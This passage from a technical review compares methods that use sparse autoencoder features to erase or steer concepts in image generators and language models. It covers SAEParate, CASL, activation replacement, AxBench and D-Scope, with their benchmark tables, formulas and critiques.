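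where $z_{i,p}$ holds the feature values at position $p$ before TopK. The weight $\alpha_{i,p}$ measures how much attention that position pays to the words for the concept, and the weights add up to one. The generator's own cross-attention supplies them. In a picture of a horse in a meadow, positions on the horse therefore count most, which avoids SAEmnesia's problem of labelling the meadow as horse.

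After scaling each $r_i$ to a vector $u_i$ of length one, they add a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LSC}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}.$$

Here $P(i)$ contains the other samples in the batch with the same label as sample $i$, $N$ is the number of samples, and $\tau$ is 0.07. Suppose a dog sample is compared with one other dog and one cat. If its cosine similarity to both is 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity to the cat drops to 0.6, the loss is about 0.01.

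Because feature values can't be negative, two patterns have a cosine of zero only if they share no active feature. The loss therefore pushes concepts towards separate sets of features, which makes the features more selective. Unlike SAEmnesia's assignment, the loss doesn't reward using one feature for a concept rather than three. Kim and colleagues also add a layer to the encoder with a smooth nonlinearity called GeLU, because a single layer may be too simple to separate overlapping concepts, but they keep the decoder linear.

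SAEParate had the best object average in the table of baselines, ahead of SalUn. It suppresses between one and four features per object, 2.4 on average. Concepts were therefore more centralised than in SAeUron, although the loss didn't require it, so SAEParate doesn't fully isolate the effect of separation from that of centralisation. Still, forcing each concept into one feature was evidently unnecessary. Compared with the published SAeUron scores, erasure rose by 16 points, while retention stayed level for other objects and fell by about one point for styles. This is a real gain in precision if methods are compared at equal damage.

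The ablations show that the result depends only loosely on separation. Kim and colleagues trained these versions on an eighth of the prompts, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. The last column gives the similarity between different objects' average feature patterns, and a lower value means the objects are better separated.

| Version | Erased | Other objects retained | Styles retained | Similarity between objects |
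|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron | 58.14 | 96.74 | 97.45 | 0.73 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.82 | 95.23 | 91.55 | 0.71 |
| Extra encoder layer only | 47.55 | 96.69 | 97.53 | 0.64 |
| Both (SAEParate) | 95.59 | 96.48 | 93.46 | 0.06 |
| Matryoshka SAE, no labels | 81.18 | 95.61 | 91.06 | 0.30 |

The contrastive loss raised erasure by 26 points on its own but barely changed the measured similarity. Adding only the extra encoder layer lowered the similarity but made erasure worse. Using the two together gave clear separation and the best erasure.

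The Matryoshka SAE in the last row uses no concept labels, so it serves as a control for supervision. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. Its erasure and retention came close to those of the contrastive loss without the extra layer. A good part of the improvement over SAeUron is therefore possible without labels, although the full method still did considerably better.

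When the researchers averaged over all positions equally instead of using the attention weights, erasure fell from 95.59 to 79.41 percent. Labels for the right part of the picture therefore work much better than labels for the whole picture. The better features came with somewhat worse reconstruction. In the same reduced setting, the SAE left 21.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2 percent for SAeUron.

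The methods differed more when they removed several objects in sequence. After SAeUron had erased buildings, bears, birds, butterflies and cats, its average retention was 4.96 percent. Its erasure scores of 98 to 100 percent mean little here, because the classifiers recognised hardly anything. SAEParate retained 87.67 percent and erased about 83 percent on average; its lowest erasure score was 66.67 percent, for butterflies. SAEmnesia's nine-object test used a different list, so its result can't be compared directly with these.

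### Erasing a combination

A stricter test of selectivity is to erase "dogs in cartoon style" while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in cartoon style. Kim and colleagues did this for 50 combinations of style and object. They report erasure, accuracy on unrelated combinations, and style and object consistency, which are measured on pictures that share only the target's style or only its object.

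| Method | Combination erased | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated combinations | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 93.49 | 91.66 | 98.82 | 94.52 |
| SalUn | 42.21 | 62.45 | 70.93 | 87.28 | 65.72 |
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 16.98 | 75.84 | 71.90 | 56.93 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.00 | 59.58 | 11.18 | 54.60 | 51.59 |

SAEmnesia wasn't designed for this task, so Kim and colleagues adapted it by giving every combination its own feature. The adapted version performed worse overall than SAeUron. The concept-assignment loss may be responsible, since it rewards the "dogs in cartoon style" feature for firing when that combination appears but never penalises it for firing on a watercolour dog.

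SAEParate's training addresses this difficulty. For the combinations, the contrastive loss gives four times the usual weight to samples that share only the object or only the style. The researchers also know the targets before training, and at least a fifth of each batch shows combinations they intend to erase. The scores therefore apply to an SAE trained for a known list of requests, and they don't measure how well a general-purpose SAE would handle a new combination.

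### Learning the edit separately from the feature

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, keep the SAE unsupervised and use labels only afterwards. They work mainly with diffusion models that generate faces without a text prompt, and train an SAE with 65,536 features on the narrowest part of the U-Net. They then freeze it and learn, for each concept, a linear map from the feature values $z$ to a change in the activation $h$:

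$$\Delta h = W_{\Delta} z + b_{\Delta}.$$

Training adjusts the map until the edited picture changes in the direction of a text such as "smiling", as judged by CLIP, while a penalty keeps the picture close to the original. The features with the largest weights in $W_{\Delta}$ count as the concept's features. To edit with a single feature $i$, the program adds

$$\Delta h = \alpha\, z_i\, w_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength and $w_i$ is the feature's column in $W_{\Delta}$.

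In CASL, the SAE determines when and where an edit acts, but a separately trained vector, rather than the feature's decoder direction, determines what the edit does. This avoids the problem that a feature may activate on one thing while its decoder direction produces another. It also means that a precise CASL edit isn't evidence that the SAE's own feature holds one concept.

To measure precision, He and colleagues introduce the editing precision ratio. Classifiers score each face for the target attribute and for other attributes before and after the edit, and the ratio is

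$$\mathrm{EPR} = \frac{\text{average absolute change in the target's score}}{\text{average absolute change in the other scores}}.$$

A ratio of 4 means the target attribute changed four times as much as a typical other attribute. Because the formula uses absolute changes, an edit that removed smiles would score as high as one that added them. The ratio also excludes any change that no classifier measures.

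The most informative comparison is with Asyrp, an earlier method that learns a change to the same activations with a similar loss but without sparse features. The table compares it with CASL's single-feature edits on 32 faces per attribute.

| Attribute | EPR, Asyrp | EPR, CASL | CLIP, Asyrp | CLIP, CASL | LPIPS, Asyrp | LPIPS, CASL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smiling | 3.199 | 4.465 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
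| Big nose | 0.938 | 1.060 | 0.173 | 0.159 | 0.275 | 0.191 |
| Young | 1.685 | 1.817 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.343 | 0.305 |
| Beard | 1.739 | 2.161 | 0.206 | 0.211 | 0.353 | 0.233 |
| Blond hair | 1.173 | 1.386 | 0.186 | 0.170 | 0.303 | 0.221 |

For smiling and beards, CASL at least matched Asyrp's CLIP similarity while changing the picture much less, which is good evidence of a more precise edit. For the other three attributes, CASL's edits were also weaker, so we would expect less unintended change. CASL also intervenes only once during denoising, while Asyrp follows its usual schedule, and a single intervention may cause less unintended change whatever direction it uses. Compared with the best of the five rivals for each attribute, CASL was clearly more precise only for smiling. Its other leads were between 0.03 and 0.13, while the precision ratios typically varied by about 1.

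In CASL, a classifier that used only the top feature for smiling was right 67.1 percent of the time on a balanced test. Accuracy rose to 85.1 percent with 4 features and 99.3 percent with 16, so information about smiling is spread over many features. But edits became less precise as the researchers used more features. When they increased the edit strength, the ratio stayed nearly constant with one feature but fell with several.

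So a single-feature edit can be fairly precise even when the concept is spread across several features. The additional features may help to recognise a smile because they respond to things that accompany it, such as raised cheeks or narrowed eyes, so strengthening them alters more of the face. If so, the best set of features for detecting a concept is larger than the best set for editing it.

### Working from a fixed list

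SAEmnesia assigns features to 70 concepts that the researchers chose before training. For a new concept, Cassano and colleagues recommend either training another SAE or using the highest-scoring feature of the existing one, as SAeUron does. They tested the second option by training on half the styles and trying to erase the other half. SAEmnesia erased 53.07 percent of the unseen styles and SAeUron erased 50.69 percent, so the benefit of supervision mostly disappears for concepts that were not in training. SAEParate erased 72.60 percent in its own version of this test, but retained only 68.49 percent of the other unseen styles.

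With one feature per concept, a list of 20,000 concepts would occupy nearly all of SAEmnesia's 20,480 features and leave few to describe anything else in a picture. A larger dictionary would make room, but Cassano and colleagues expect that keeping the assignments stable and distinct would be harder than finding the space, since similar concepts interfere with each other even in a list of 70.

A few labels are sometimes enough. Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate to erase golden retrievers using only two labels, one for golden retrievers and one for 13 other breeds combined. It erased every golden retriever and retained 77.2 percent of the other dogs, whereas SAeUron erased 75.0 percent of golden retrievers and retained 33.1 percent of the other dogs. Whoever chooses the labels still has to anticipate which similar concepts to keep. CASL needs even less preparation, because adding a concept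 only requires training one more linear map on the frozen SAE, which takes minutes.

Neither SAEmnesia nor SAEParate has done well yet on newer generators. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia raised erasure to 63.63 percent, from 13.92 with an unsupervised SAE, but retention of other objects fell from 85.55 percent to 45.15. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, a diffusion transformer, SAEParate erased 71.7 percent, compared with 43.3 for SAeUron, but retained 60.3 percent, compared with 70.8. Both tests used classifiers trained on the older generator's pictures, so the absolute scores are unreliable. But the methods in each comparison were scored by the same classifiers, and in both cases the supervised SAE erased more and retained less.

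## Using features to find a concept but not to change it

SAEmnesia ties each object to a single feature, yet people judged most of its edited pictures to be corrupted. *Look But Don't Touch*, published in June 2026 by three of SAEmnesia's authors and two new co-authors, argues that SAE features are good for finding an object but bad for removing it. Cassano and colleagues attribute the problem to steering itself, which pushes the generator's activations to values that don't normally occur. They instead use the features only to locate the object, then replace the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same picture.

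### How far steering moves the activations

The study covers four SAEs. Two of them, SAeUron and SAEmnesia, multiply the chosen features by a negative number and, in this implementation, replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. The third is a guided SAE, a design that Härle and colleagues developed for language models and Cassano and colleagues adapted to Stable Diffusion. It uses labels during training to tie features to concepts, much as SAEmnesia does. The fourth is the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained without labels on block up.0.1 of SDXL Turbo.

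With the guided SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE, the program keeps the original activation and moves it away from the concept along the decoder direction. It does this by a fixed amount wherever a feature for the concept fires above its average. (The printed formula subtracts a negative multiple of the direction, which would strengthen the concept, so one of the signs is presumably wrong.)

To measure the shift, the researchers generated a picture of each object with and without steering and recorded the activations where the SAE had detected the object. The table shows the percentage of these activations that fell outside the original distribution at each method's median multiplier. The last column gives the artefact rate on the full benchmark, also as a percentage.

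| Method | Single values outside | Activation lengths outside | Artefact rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 51.3 | 57.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| Guided SAE | 18.8 | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7 | 100 | 61.0 |

Most unedited activations had a length of about 100, while some steered ones reached 1,000. Steering therefore produces out-of-distribution activations, but their number is a poor predictor of image artefacts. The guided SAE pushed nearly every activation to an abnormal length but had the fewest artefacts. The SDXL Turbo SAE had three times as many abnormal values as SAeUron but only slightly more artefacts. Four methods on two generators are too few to establish a relation between abnormal activations and artefacts.

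Artefacts in edited pictures can't come only from a poor copy of the activation, which is what SAeUron uses when it drops the reconstruction error. The guided SAE and SDXL Turbo edits keep that error, and 43 and 61 percent of their pictures, respectively, still had artefacts.

### Overwriting the marked positions

The replacement method starts with the features that the importance score links to a concept. At each denoising step, the program marks a position if any of these features exceeds its average on a validation set. If $M_p = 1$ for marked positions and 0 for the others, the new activation is

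$$x'_p = \begin{cases} x_p & \text{if } M_p = 0,\\ x_q & \text{if } M_p = 1,\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is an unmarked position chosen at random. In a picture of a horse in a meadow, the program copies activations from the grass and sky over the horse, and the rest of the network turns this patchwork into a picture. If every position is marked, the program uses random noise instead.

By default, the program also widens the mask by one position in every direction, because neighbouring positions may hold traces of the object. The method has no steering strength to tune, whereas the steering methods required trying six to nine multipliers for each concept.

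The table compares steering with replacement, using the same SAE in each pair of rows. All figures are percentages.

| SAE | Edit | Artefact rate | Erased | Other objects retained | Styles retained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron | Steering | 57.0 | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 |
| | Replacement | 16.3 | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 |
| SAEmnesia | Steering | 49.8 | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 |
| | Replacement | 15.5 | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 |
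| Guided SAE | Steering | 43.1 | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 |
| | Replacement | 22.5 | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Steering | 61.0 | 13.92 | 85.55 | – |
| | Replacement | 8.0 | 14.41 | 86.06 | – |

Replacement produced far fewer artefacts than steering with every SAE. With SAeUron, the share of pictures in which the concept was erased without artefacts was at most 43 percent with steering and at least 69 percent with replacement. That share rose from at most 50 to at least 76 percent with SAEmnesia, and from at most 57 to at least 71 percent with the guided SAE. These bounds assume that the erasure and artefact rates describe the same pictures.

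People saw an even larger difference. In the 150-picture study, they marked 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's steered pictures as corrupted, but 10.0 percent of those edited by replacement. In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's steering with replacement on 47 pairs of pictures. They preferred replacement in 885 (95.5 percent) of the 927 judgements that were not ties. The other 256 judgements were ties, and in 231 of them, or about a fifth of all judgements, the participant rated both the steered picture and the one edited by replacement as bad.

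In the nudity test, the judge model found artefacts in 98 percent of the pictures that SAEmnesia had steered, so many of SAEmnesia's apparent successes were probably ruined pictures. Replacement lowered the artefact rate to 39.7 percent and the number of exposed body parts from 47 to 27. With SAeUron's features, replacement raised the number of exposed body parts slightly, from 18 to 21.

How replacement compares with SAeUron depends on which SAeUron scores are used. Compared with the scores that Cywiński and Deja published, replacement erases more objects (85.37 percent instead of 78.82), but its retention scores are about 14 points lower for other objects and 9 points lower for styles. SAeUron's artefact rate of 57 percent also comes from the rerun by Cassano and colleagues, so the original implementation may have produced fewer artefacts.

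### What good localisation is worth

The type of intervention affected artefact rates more than how centralised the features were. SAEmnesia and the guided SAE, whose features are more centralised than SAeUron's, had artefact rates only 7 and 14 points lower, so the scattering of concepts over many features in SAeUron does not explain most of the artefacts from steering. On the same generator, switching from steering to replacement lowered the rate by 21 to 41 points.

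Localisation did matter for finding the object. The next table shows erasure, with retention of other objects in brackets, for masks widened by zero, one or two positions.

| SAE | Not widened | One position | Two positions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron | 49.12 (95.57) | 85.37 (81.14) | 88.82 (84.57) |
| SAEmnesia | 77.84 (95.73) | 91.37 (91.92) | 93.92 (85.16) |
| Guided SAE | 93.33 (95.39) | 94.02 (96.11) | 91.72 (84.61) |

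Without a widened mask, SAeUron's features erased only about half of the objects, which is hard to reconcile with Cassano and colleagues' description of the detection as remarkably precise. They attribute the need for a wider mask to information about an object spreading into neighbouring patches, but the guided SAE barely needed widening on the same generator. SAeUron's features more likely cover only parts of an object, such as ears or paws, although the guided SAE might also need less widening because it marks a larger area to begin with.

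Widening the mask enlarges false detections along with correct ones. If the features mark a square of 5 by 5 positions, widening it by one position in every direction enlarges it from 25 positions to 49. SAeUron's retention of other objects fell by 14 points when the researchers widened the mask by one position.

Replacement also discards the whole activation. SAeUron's steering instead changes the activation in proportion to how strongly the feature fires, so a cat feature that fires faintly on a dog shifts it only a little. Selectivity therefore matters more for replacement, because even a weak false detection can remove part of the wrong animal.

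The results also varied between objects. With SAeUron's features, replacement reduced the artefact rate from 98.0 to 3.9 percent for birds and from 74.5 to 5.9 percent for bears. For dogs it fell only from 56.9 to 52.9 percent, and for humans it stayed at 31.4 percent. These figures are consistent with a sample of 51 pictures per object, in which case the improvement for dogs is two pictures.

Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object, but they don't publish detection scores. Poor detection doesn't obviously explain artefacts, because a mask that misses the dog entirely should leave a normal picture of a dog. A mask that covers nearly everything could cause them, since the program would then fill the picture with copies of the few remaining patches.

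On SDXL Turbo, neither method seems to have erased anything. After replacement, the classifier mislabelled 14.41 percent of the target objects, but it also mislabelled 13.94 percent of the objects meant to remain. Steering gave almost the same figures. The low artefact rate of 8 percent is therefore not evidence of clean erasure. The choice of block may explain this, because Surkov and colleagues had found that up.0.1 mostly controls colour and texture. If earlier blocks had already fixed the shape of a horse, overwriting patches in up.0.1 could leave the horse in the image.

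### Does replacement work because the activations are normal?

Replacement inserts only vectors that the generator has just produced, and Cassano and colleagues conclude that the method avoids artefacts because it keeps the activations in distribution. They confirmed that the inserted vectors are distributed much like all the vectors in the picture. That result is almost inevitable, since the program takes the vectors from the same picture. The comparison also doesn't test how the vectors are arranged, and an arrangement can be unusual even if every vector in it is normal, as when fragments of sky are scattered through a meadow.

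Replacement also removes more information about the horse than steering does. Steering changes an activation only along the decoder directions of the chosen features and leaves the rest of that information in place, while replacement removes all of it from the marked positions at that block. The cleaner pictures could therefore come from more complete removal as well as from normal activations.

The researchers tried one variant that could separate these explanations. Using SAEmnesia's mask, they replaced the marked activations with random noise, which removes the object's information without inserting normal activations. The three accuracies averaged 89.86 percent, compared with 90.95 percent for random patches from the same picture, so normal activations weren't essential for good benchmark scores. They may still be needed to avoid artefacts, but the researchers don't report an artefact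 rate for the noise variant.

Cassano and colleagues also tried copying the nearest unmarked patch instead of a random one. In one comparison with the same mask, erasure fell from 77.84 to 59.51 percent, probably because nearby patches contain more traces of the object. The nearest patches retained slightly more of the other concepts, so random patches were not better on every measure, contrary to what they claim.

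Replacement didn't make erasure more robust. Under the attack that searches for five extra tokens, SAeUron's erasure fell to 28.3 percent with replacement and 34.2 percent with steering. SAEmnesia's fell to 56.2 percent with replacement and 57.5 percent with steering.

SAEParate addresses the problem that similar concepts share features, which Kim and colleagues treat as separate from the choice of intervention. Replacement can't fix shared features, because a mask for cats that also covers dogs will still erase dogs. Cassano and colleagues didn't test replacement with SAEParate, whose more selective features might give better masks.

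### The same dispute about language models

On *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, SAEs did worse than simple methods at both detection and steering. Cassano and colleagues link their result to this benchmark, but they cite it as showing that SAEs excel at detection and underperform at steering.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma-2. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, some of which used a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

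| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with an automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is a dense direction, calculated as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. A linear probe uses a direction trained only to classify. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, which is good evidence that features that are better at detecting a concept aren't necessarily better at steering it. This gap isn't unique to SAEs, since the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. ReFT-r1 did well on both tasks, so one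 direction can both detect and steer if it is trained to do both.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why detection can't guarantee control. Let $F(x)$ be a model's output for activation $x$, and let $\zeta$ be a direction in which the activations never vary on ordinary prompts. A second model could have the output

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1),$$

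where $x_1$ is one of the ordinary activations. The extra term is zero on every ordinary prompt, so the two models look identical to anyone who only observes them. If an edit adds the vector $u$, however, their outputs differ by $\zeta \cdot u$, which can have any size or sign. Firing patterns therefore can't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation somewhere new.

Researchers who can compute gradients through the network can do better by measuring how sensitive its output is to each direction. In tests on four language models, Guo and colleagues used this gradient to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of an answer. The predictions had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for predictions from firing patterns. The gap looks larger than it is because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change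 as wrong, and firing patterns often led to that prediction.

In *Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the problem to how features are chosen and labeled. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature that fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others got that label. They also required a minimum output score, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each feature.

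On Gemma-2-9B, the labels from several forums brought SAE steering close to AxBench's scores for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so among the best-matched features, what a feature fired on predicted its effect fairly well. Wu and colleagues had themselves attributed the SAEs' low scores partly to AxBench's automatic labels, which often describe single words or parts of words and miss broader ideas.

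Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used the same steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for each concept. The new labels were simpler than AxBench's, and prompting improved with them too. The LoRA scores come from the original concepts, so LoRA might also have improved with the new labels. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

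These experiments test whether a model can add a topic to an answer, while Cassano and colleagues test removal. One working route to the topic is enough to add baseball, but removing a horse requires blocking every route the generator could use to draw it.

### Directions or multipliers?

Smaller multipliers along the same directions don't erase objects cleanly either. In Cassano and colleagues' horse example, weak multipliers left the horse partly visible, while strong ones ruined the picture. The multipliers have to be large because the chosen directions at one block carry only part of what the generator uses, as Cywiński and Deja's test with features set to zero had suggested.

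The size of an edit does damage of its own, at least in language models. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a language model. They steered Llama-8B along 500 randomly chosen SAE directions, then added noise to each steered activation and had the diffusion model remove it. This moves an unusual activation back towards normal values while keeping much of the edit. The corrected answers contained more of the concept at the same level of fluency. This correction shouldn't have helped if the directions had been entirely wrong. Luo and colleagues conclude that abnormal activations are one cause of failed steering, alongside features whose directions don't match what they fire on.

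Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the trouble begins with large pushes. When they pushed a feature by up to its highest observed activation, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect almost every time. At five times that distance, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. SAeUron can push features that far. In the earlier example, it moved an object feature by nine times its current activation, although the comparison is rough because that activation may not be the feature's highest.

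A direction that works for a small push can also fail for a large one. Suppose the normal activations for a concept lie on a circle of radius 1. A step of length $s$ along the tangent ends at a distance of $\sqrt{1+s^2} - 1$ from the circle, which is 0.005 for a step of 0.1 but 1.24 for a step of 2. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports this kind of failure in questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line between days produced unnatural outputs, while steering along a curve fitted to the activations gave smooth transitions from one day to the next. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes the same idea in its theory of steering.

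*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to text-to-image models. Instead of a fixed direction, the method learns a curve $g$ through the activations and an encoder $e$ that gives each activation's position on it. Steering by an amount $\alpha$ adds

$$g\big(e(x) + \alpha\big) - g\big(e(x)\big).$$

If the curve is straight, this is ordinary steering along a fixed direction. If it bends, the direction changes with the starting point, so a large edit can follow the normal activations.

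Researchers could separate the two causes in an image generator by keeping SAeUron's directions but restoring each steered activation to its original length. If the artefacts disappeared and the images still contained no horse, the size of the edit would have been the main problem. If the horse reappeared, the directions would be too weak to remove it without an excessively large edit. Steering with a random vector of equal length would show how much damage any edit of that size does, and steering with a dense direction would show whether the weakness is specific to SAE features.

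## Choosing one feature for a requested edit in diffusion transformers

A user who wants to turn the dress in a picture red has to find one suitable feature among tens of thousands. To make their FLUX.1 features easier to search, Shabalin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash describe them. The model looked at the images that most strongly activated a feature and wrote a description, which it then used to judge whether other images belonged to the same feature. SAE features scored better on this test than individual neurons and about the same as ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations), which builds its dictionary from recorded activations instead of learning directions. But on inspection, ITDA features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while SAE features stood for objects such as hats and faces. A good description score therefore doesn't show what kind of edit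 a feature could make.

The evidence for steering FLUX.1 consists of examples. Strengthening a feature often added what its top images showed, provided the prompt already suggested it. Suppressing a feature sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits the image that earlier layers have begun to form. Since they didn't measure success rates or side effects, their examples can't show how precise a typical edit is.

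### Searching the dictionary by text

D-Scope, the method of Xu and colleagues, compares a request such as "red dress" with the image patches that activate each feature, so it needs no written descriptions of the features.

Xu and colleagues' 150 SAEs cover five layers each of SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, three activation rules and five ways of preparing the input. The rules are TopK, ReLU with a penalty on total activation (L1), and JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Each SAE has 18,432 features, but many may be useless for a search. One TopK SAE at an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97 percent of the variance using 1.5 percent of its features. Setting the SAE's initial offset to the centre of the activations, instead of zero, brought more features into use in every matched comparison. The steering experiments use the 15 SAEs at the middle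 layer of each generator.

To build the search index, the researchers generated 10,000 pictures. For each feature and picture, they found the token where the feature fired most strongly and cut out a patch four tokens wide around it. They kept the 64 patches with the highest activations for each feature and dropped features that had fired in fewer than 64 pictures. This left between 373 and 18,298 searchable features per SAE.

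SigLIP 2 turns patch $j$ of feature $i$ into a vector $e_{ij}$ of length one. If the feature's activation at that patch is $a_{ij}$, its visual centroid is

$$v_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\, e_{ij}}{\big\lVert \sum_j a_{ij}\, e_{ij} \big\rVert} .$$

SigLIP 2 also turns the request $q$ into a vector $t(q)$ of length one. Direct retrieval chooses the feature whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to $t(q)$. But "red dress" names an object as well as a colour, so the winner may be a feature for dresses in general. Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference text $q_{\mathrm{base}}$, in this case "dress", and searches with

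$$r = \frac{t(q) - t(q_{\mathrm{base}})}{\lVert t(q) - t(q_{\mathrm{base}})\rVert} .$$

In a simplified example with one coordinate for "red" and one for "dress", let the text "red dress" be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "dress" be $(0, 1)$. Direct retrieval gives a dress feature at $(0, 1)$ a score of 0.8 and a red feature at $(1, 0)$ a score of 0.6, so it picks the dress feature instead of the red one. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives $(0.6, -0.2)$, or about $(0.95, -0.32)$ at length one. The red feature now scores about 0.95 and the dress feature about $-0.32$. If the original prompt asks for a blue dress, the reference text to subtract is "blue dress" instead of "dress".

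Unlike the selection in RIEBench, D-Scope's search doesn't require an image of the finished edit. D-Scope chooses a feature by what activates it, without checking its decoder direction, and then uses that direction to make the edit. Its results therefore depend on how well the direction matches what activates the feature.

### How much one feature can change

The program applies its masked edit at every denoising step. It tests ten strengths, from 5 to 150 percent of a typical activation's length, and keeps the one with the largest target gain.

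The table gives averages over the 1,000 cases, in thousandths. Target gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity to the request, and outside change is LPIPS outside the object. The SAE rows show the average of 15 SAEs, with the range in brackets. SANA is the slower, multi-step model that SANA-Sprint is based on, and Xu and colleagues reused the SANA-Sprint SAEs for SANA.

| Generator | Edit | Target gain | Outside change |
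|---|---|---:|---:|
| SANA-Sprint | New prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| | Dense direction | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| | SAE feature, direct | 21.8 (15.2–26.2) | 160.9 (147.4–169.3) |
| | SAE feature, contrastive | 30.6 (25.6–33.4) | 160.1 (153.0–176.0) |
| Nitro | New prompt | 36.4 | 289.6 |
| | Dense direction | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| | SAE feature, direct | 17.9 (13.8–21.5) | 57.6 (52.9–64.3) |
| | SAE feature, contrastive | 19.9 (16.2–22.6) | 52.2 (47.3–56.2) |
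| SANA | New prompt | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| | Dense direction | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| | SAE feature, direct | 19.8 (14.6–23.1) | 221.7 (213.3–230.8) |
| | SAE feature, contrastive | 28.4 (25.0–30.0) | 238.5 (229.5–254.6) |

With contrastive retrieval, a feature from the best SAE reached 86 percent of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78 percent on Nitro. The averages over all 15 SAEs were 79 percent on SANA-Sprint, 82 percent on SANA and 69 percent on Nitro. This is a good result for a feature found from text alone, since the dense direction requires the finished edit. On Nitro, however, a new prompt gained more than the dense direction, and the best SAE feature reached only 62 percent of the new prompt's gain.

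Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons. It raised the average gain by 40 percent on SANA-Sprint and 44 percent on SANA, but by only 11 percent on Nitro. Changing colours and patterns was easier than changing state or shape, such as opening a closed umbrella. An open umbrella extends well beyond the outline of a closed one, so the mask may be part of the problem, as it probably was for RIEBench's pose edits.

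The size of the index mattered surprisingly little on Nitro. With contrastive retrieval, the smallest index there, with 373 features, gave a gain of 16.2, while one with 18,189 features gave 18.5. An index 49 times as large should offer much better matches for 100 different targets. A few general features may be enough for most requests, or part of the gain may not depend on which feature the search finds.

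The benchmark comparison doesn't include a random feature with the same choice of ten strengths, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the strength. Direct retrieval benefits from the same choice, so the additional 8.8 thousandths from contrastive retrieval on SANA-Sprint is better evidence that the choice of feature matters. On Nitro, contrastive retrieval adds only 2.0 thousandths.

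### Side effects compared with a dense direction

On SANA-Sprint and SANA, features chosen by contrastive retrieval from every SAE changed the target less and the surroundings more than the dense direction did. On Nitro, they all changed the surroundings less, but their gains were also much smaller, at 16.2 to 22.6 compared with 29.0 for the dense direction, so the Nitro figures don't show that the features were more precise.

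Dividing the outside change by the target gain gives a rough comparison. On average, contrastive retrieval caused 5.2 units of outside change per unit of gain on SANA-Sprint, 2.6 on Nitro and 8.4 on SANA. The dense direction caused 3.8, 2.1 and 6.3. All 45 combinations of SAE and generator had a higher ratio than the dense direction on the same generator. The ratio would be unfair to weak edits if every edit, however small, caused some fixed amount of outside change. That could matter on Nitro, but on the other two generators it is clear which method did better without the ratio.

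The dense direction has advantages unrelated to sparsity. It is the difference between the desired and the original activations, so it can subtract blue from a blue dress while adding red, whereas D-Scope only adds the feature for red. The dense direction is also specific to each picture, but D-Scope uses the same direction for every picture with the same request and reference. A fairer comparison would use a dense direction averaged over earlier pictures of red dresses and other dresses, which, like D-Scope, wouldn't need the finished edit.

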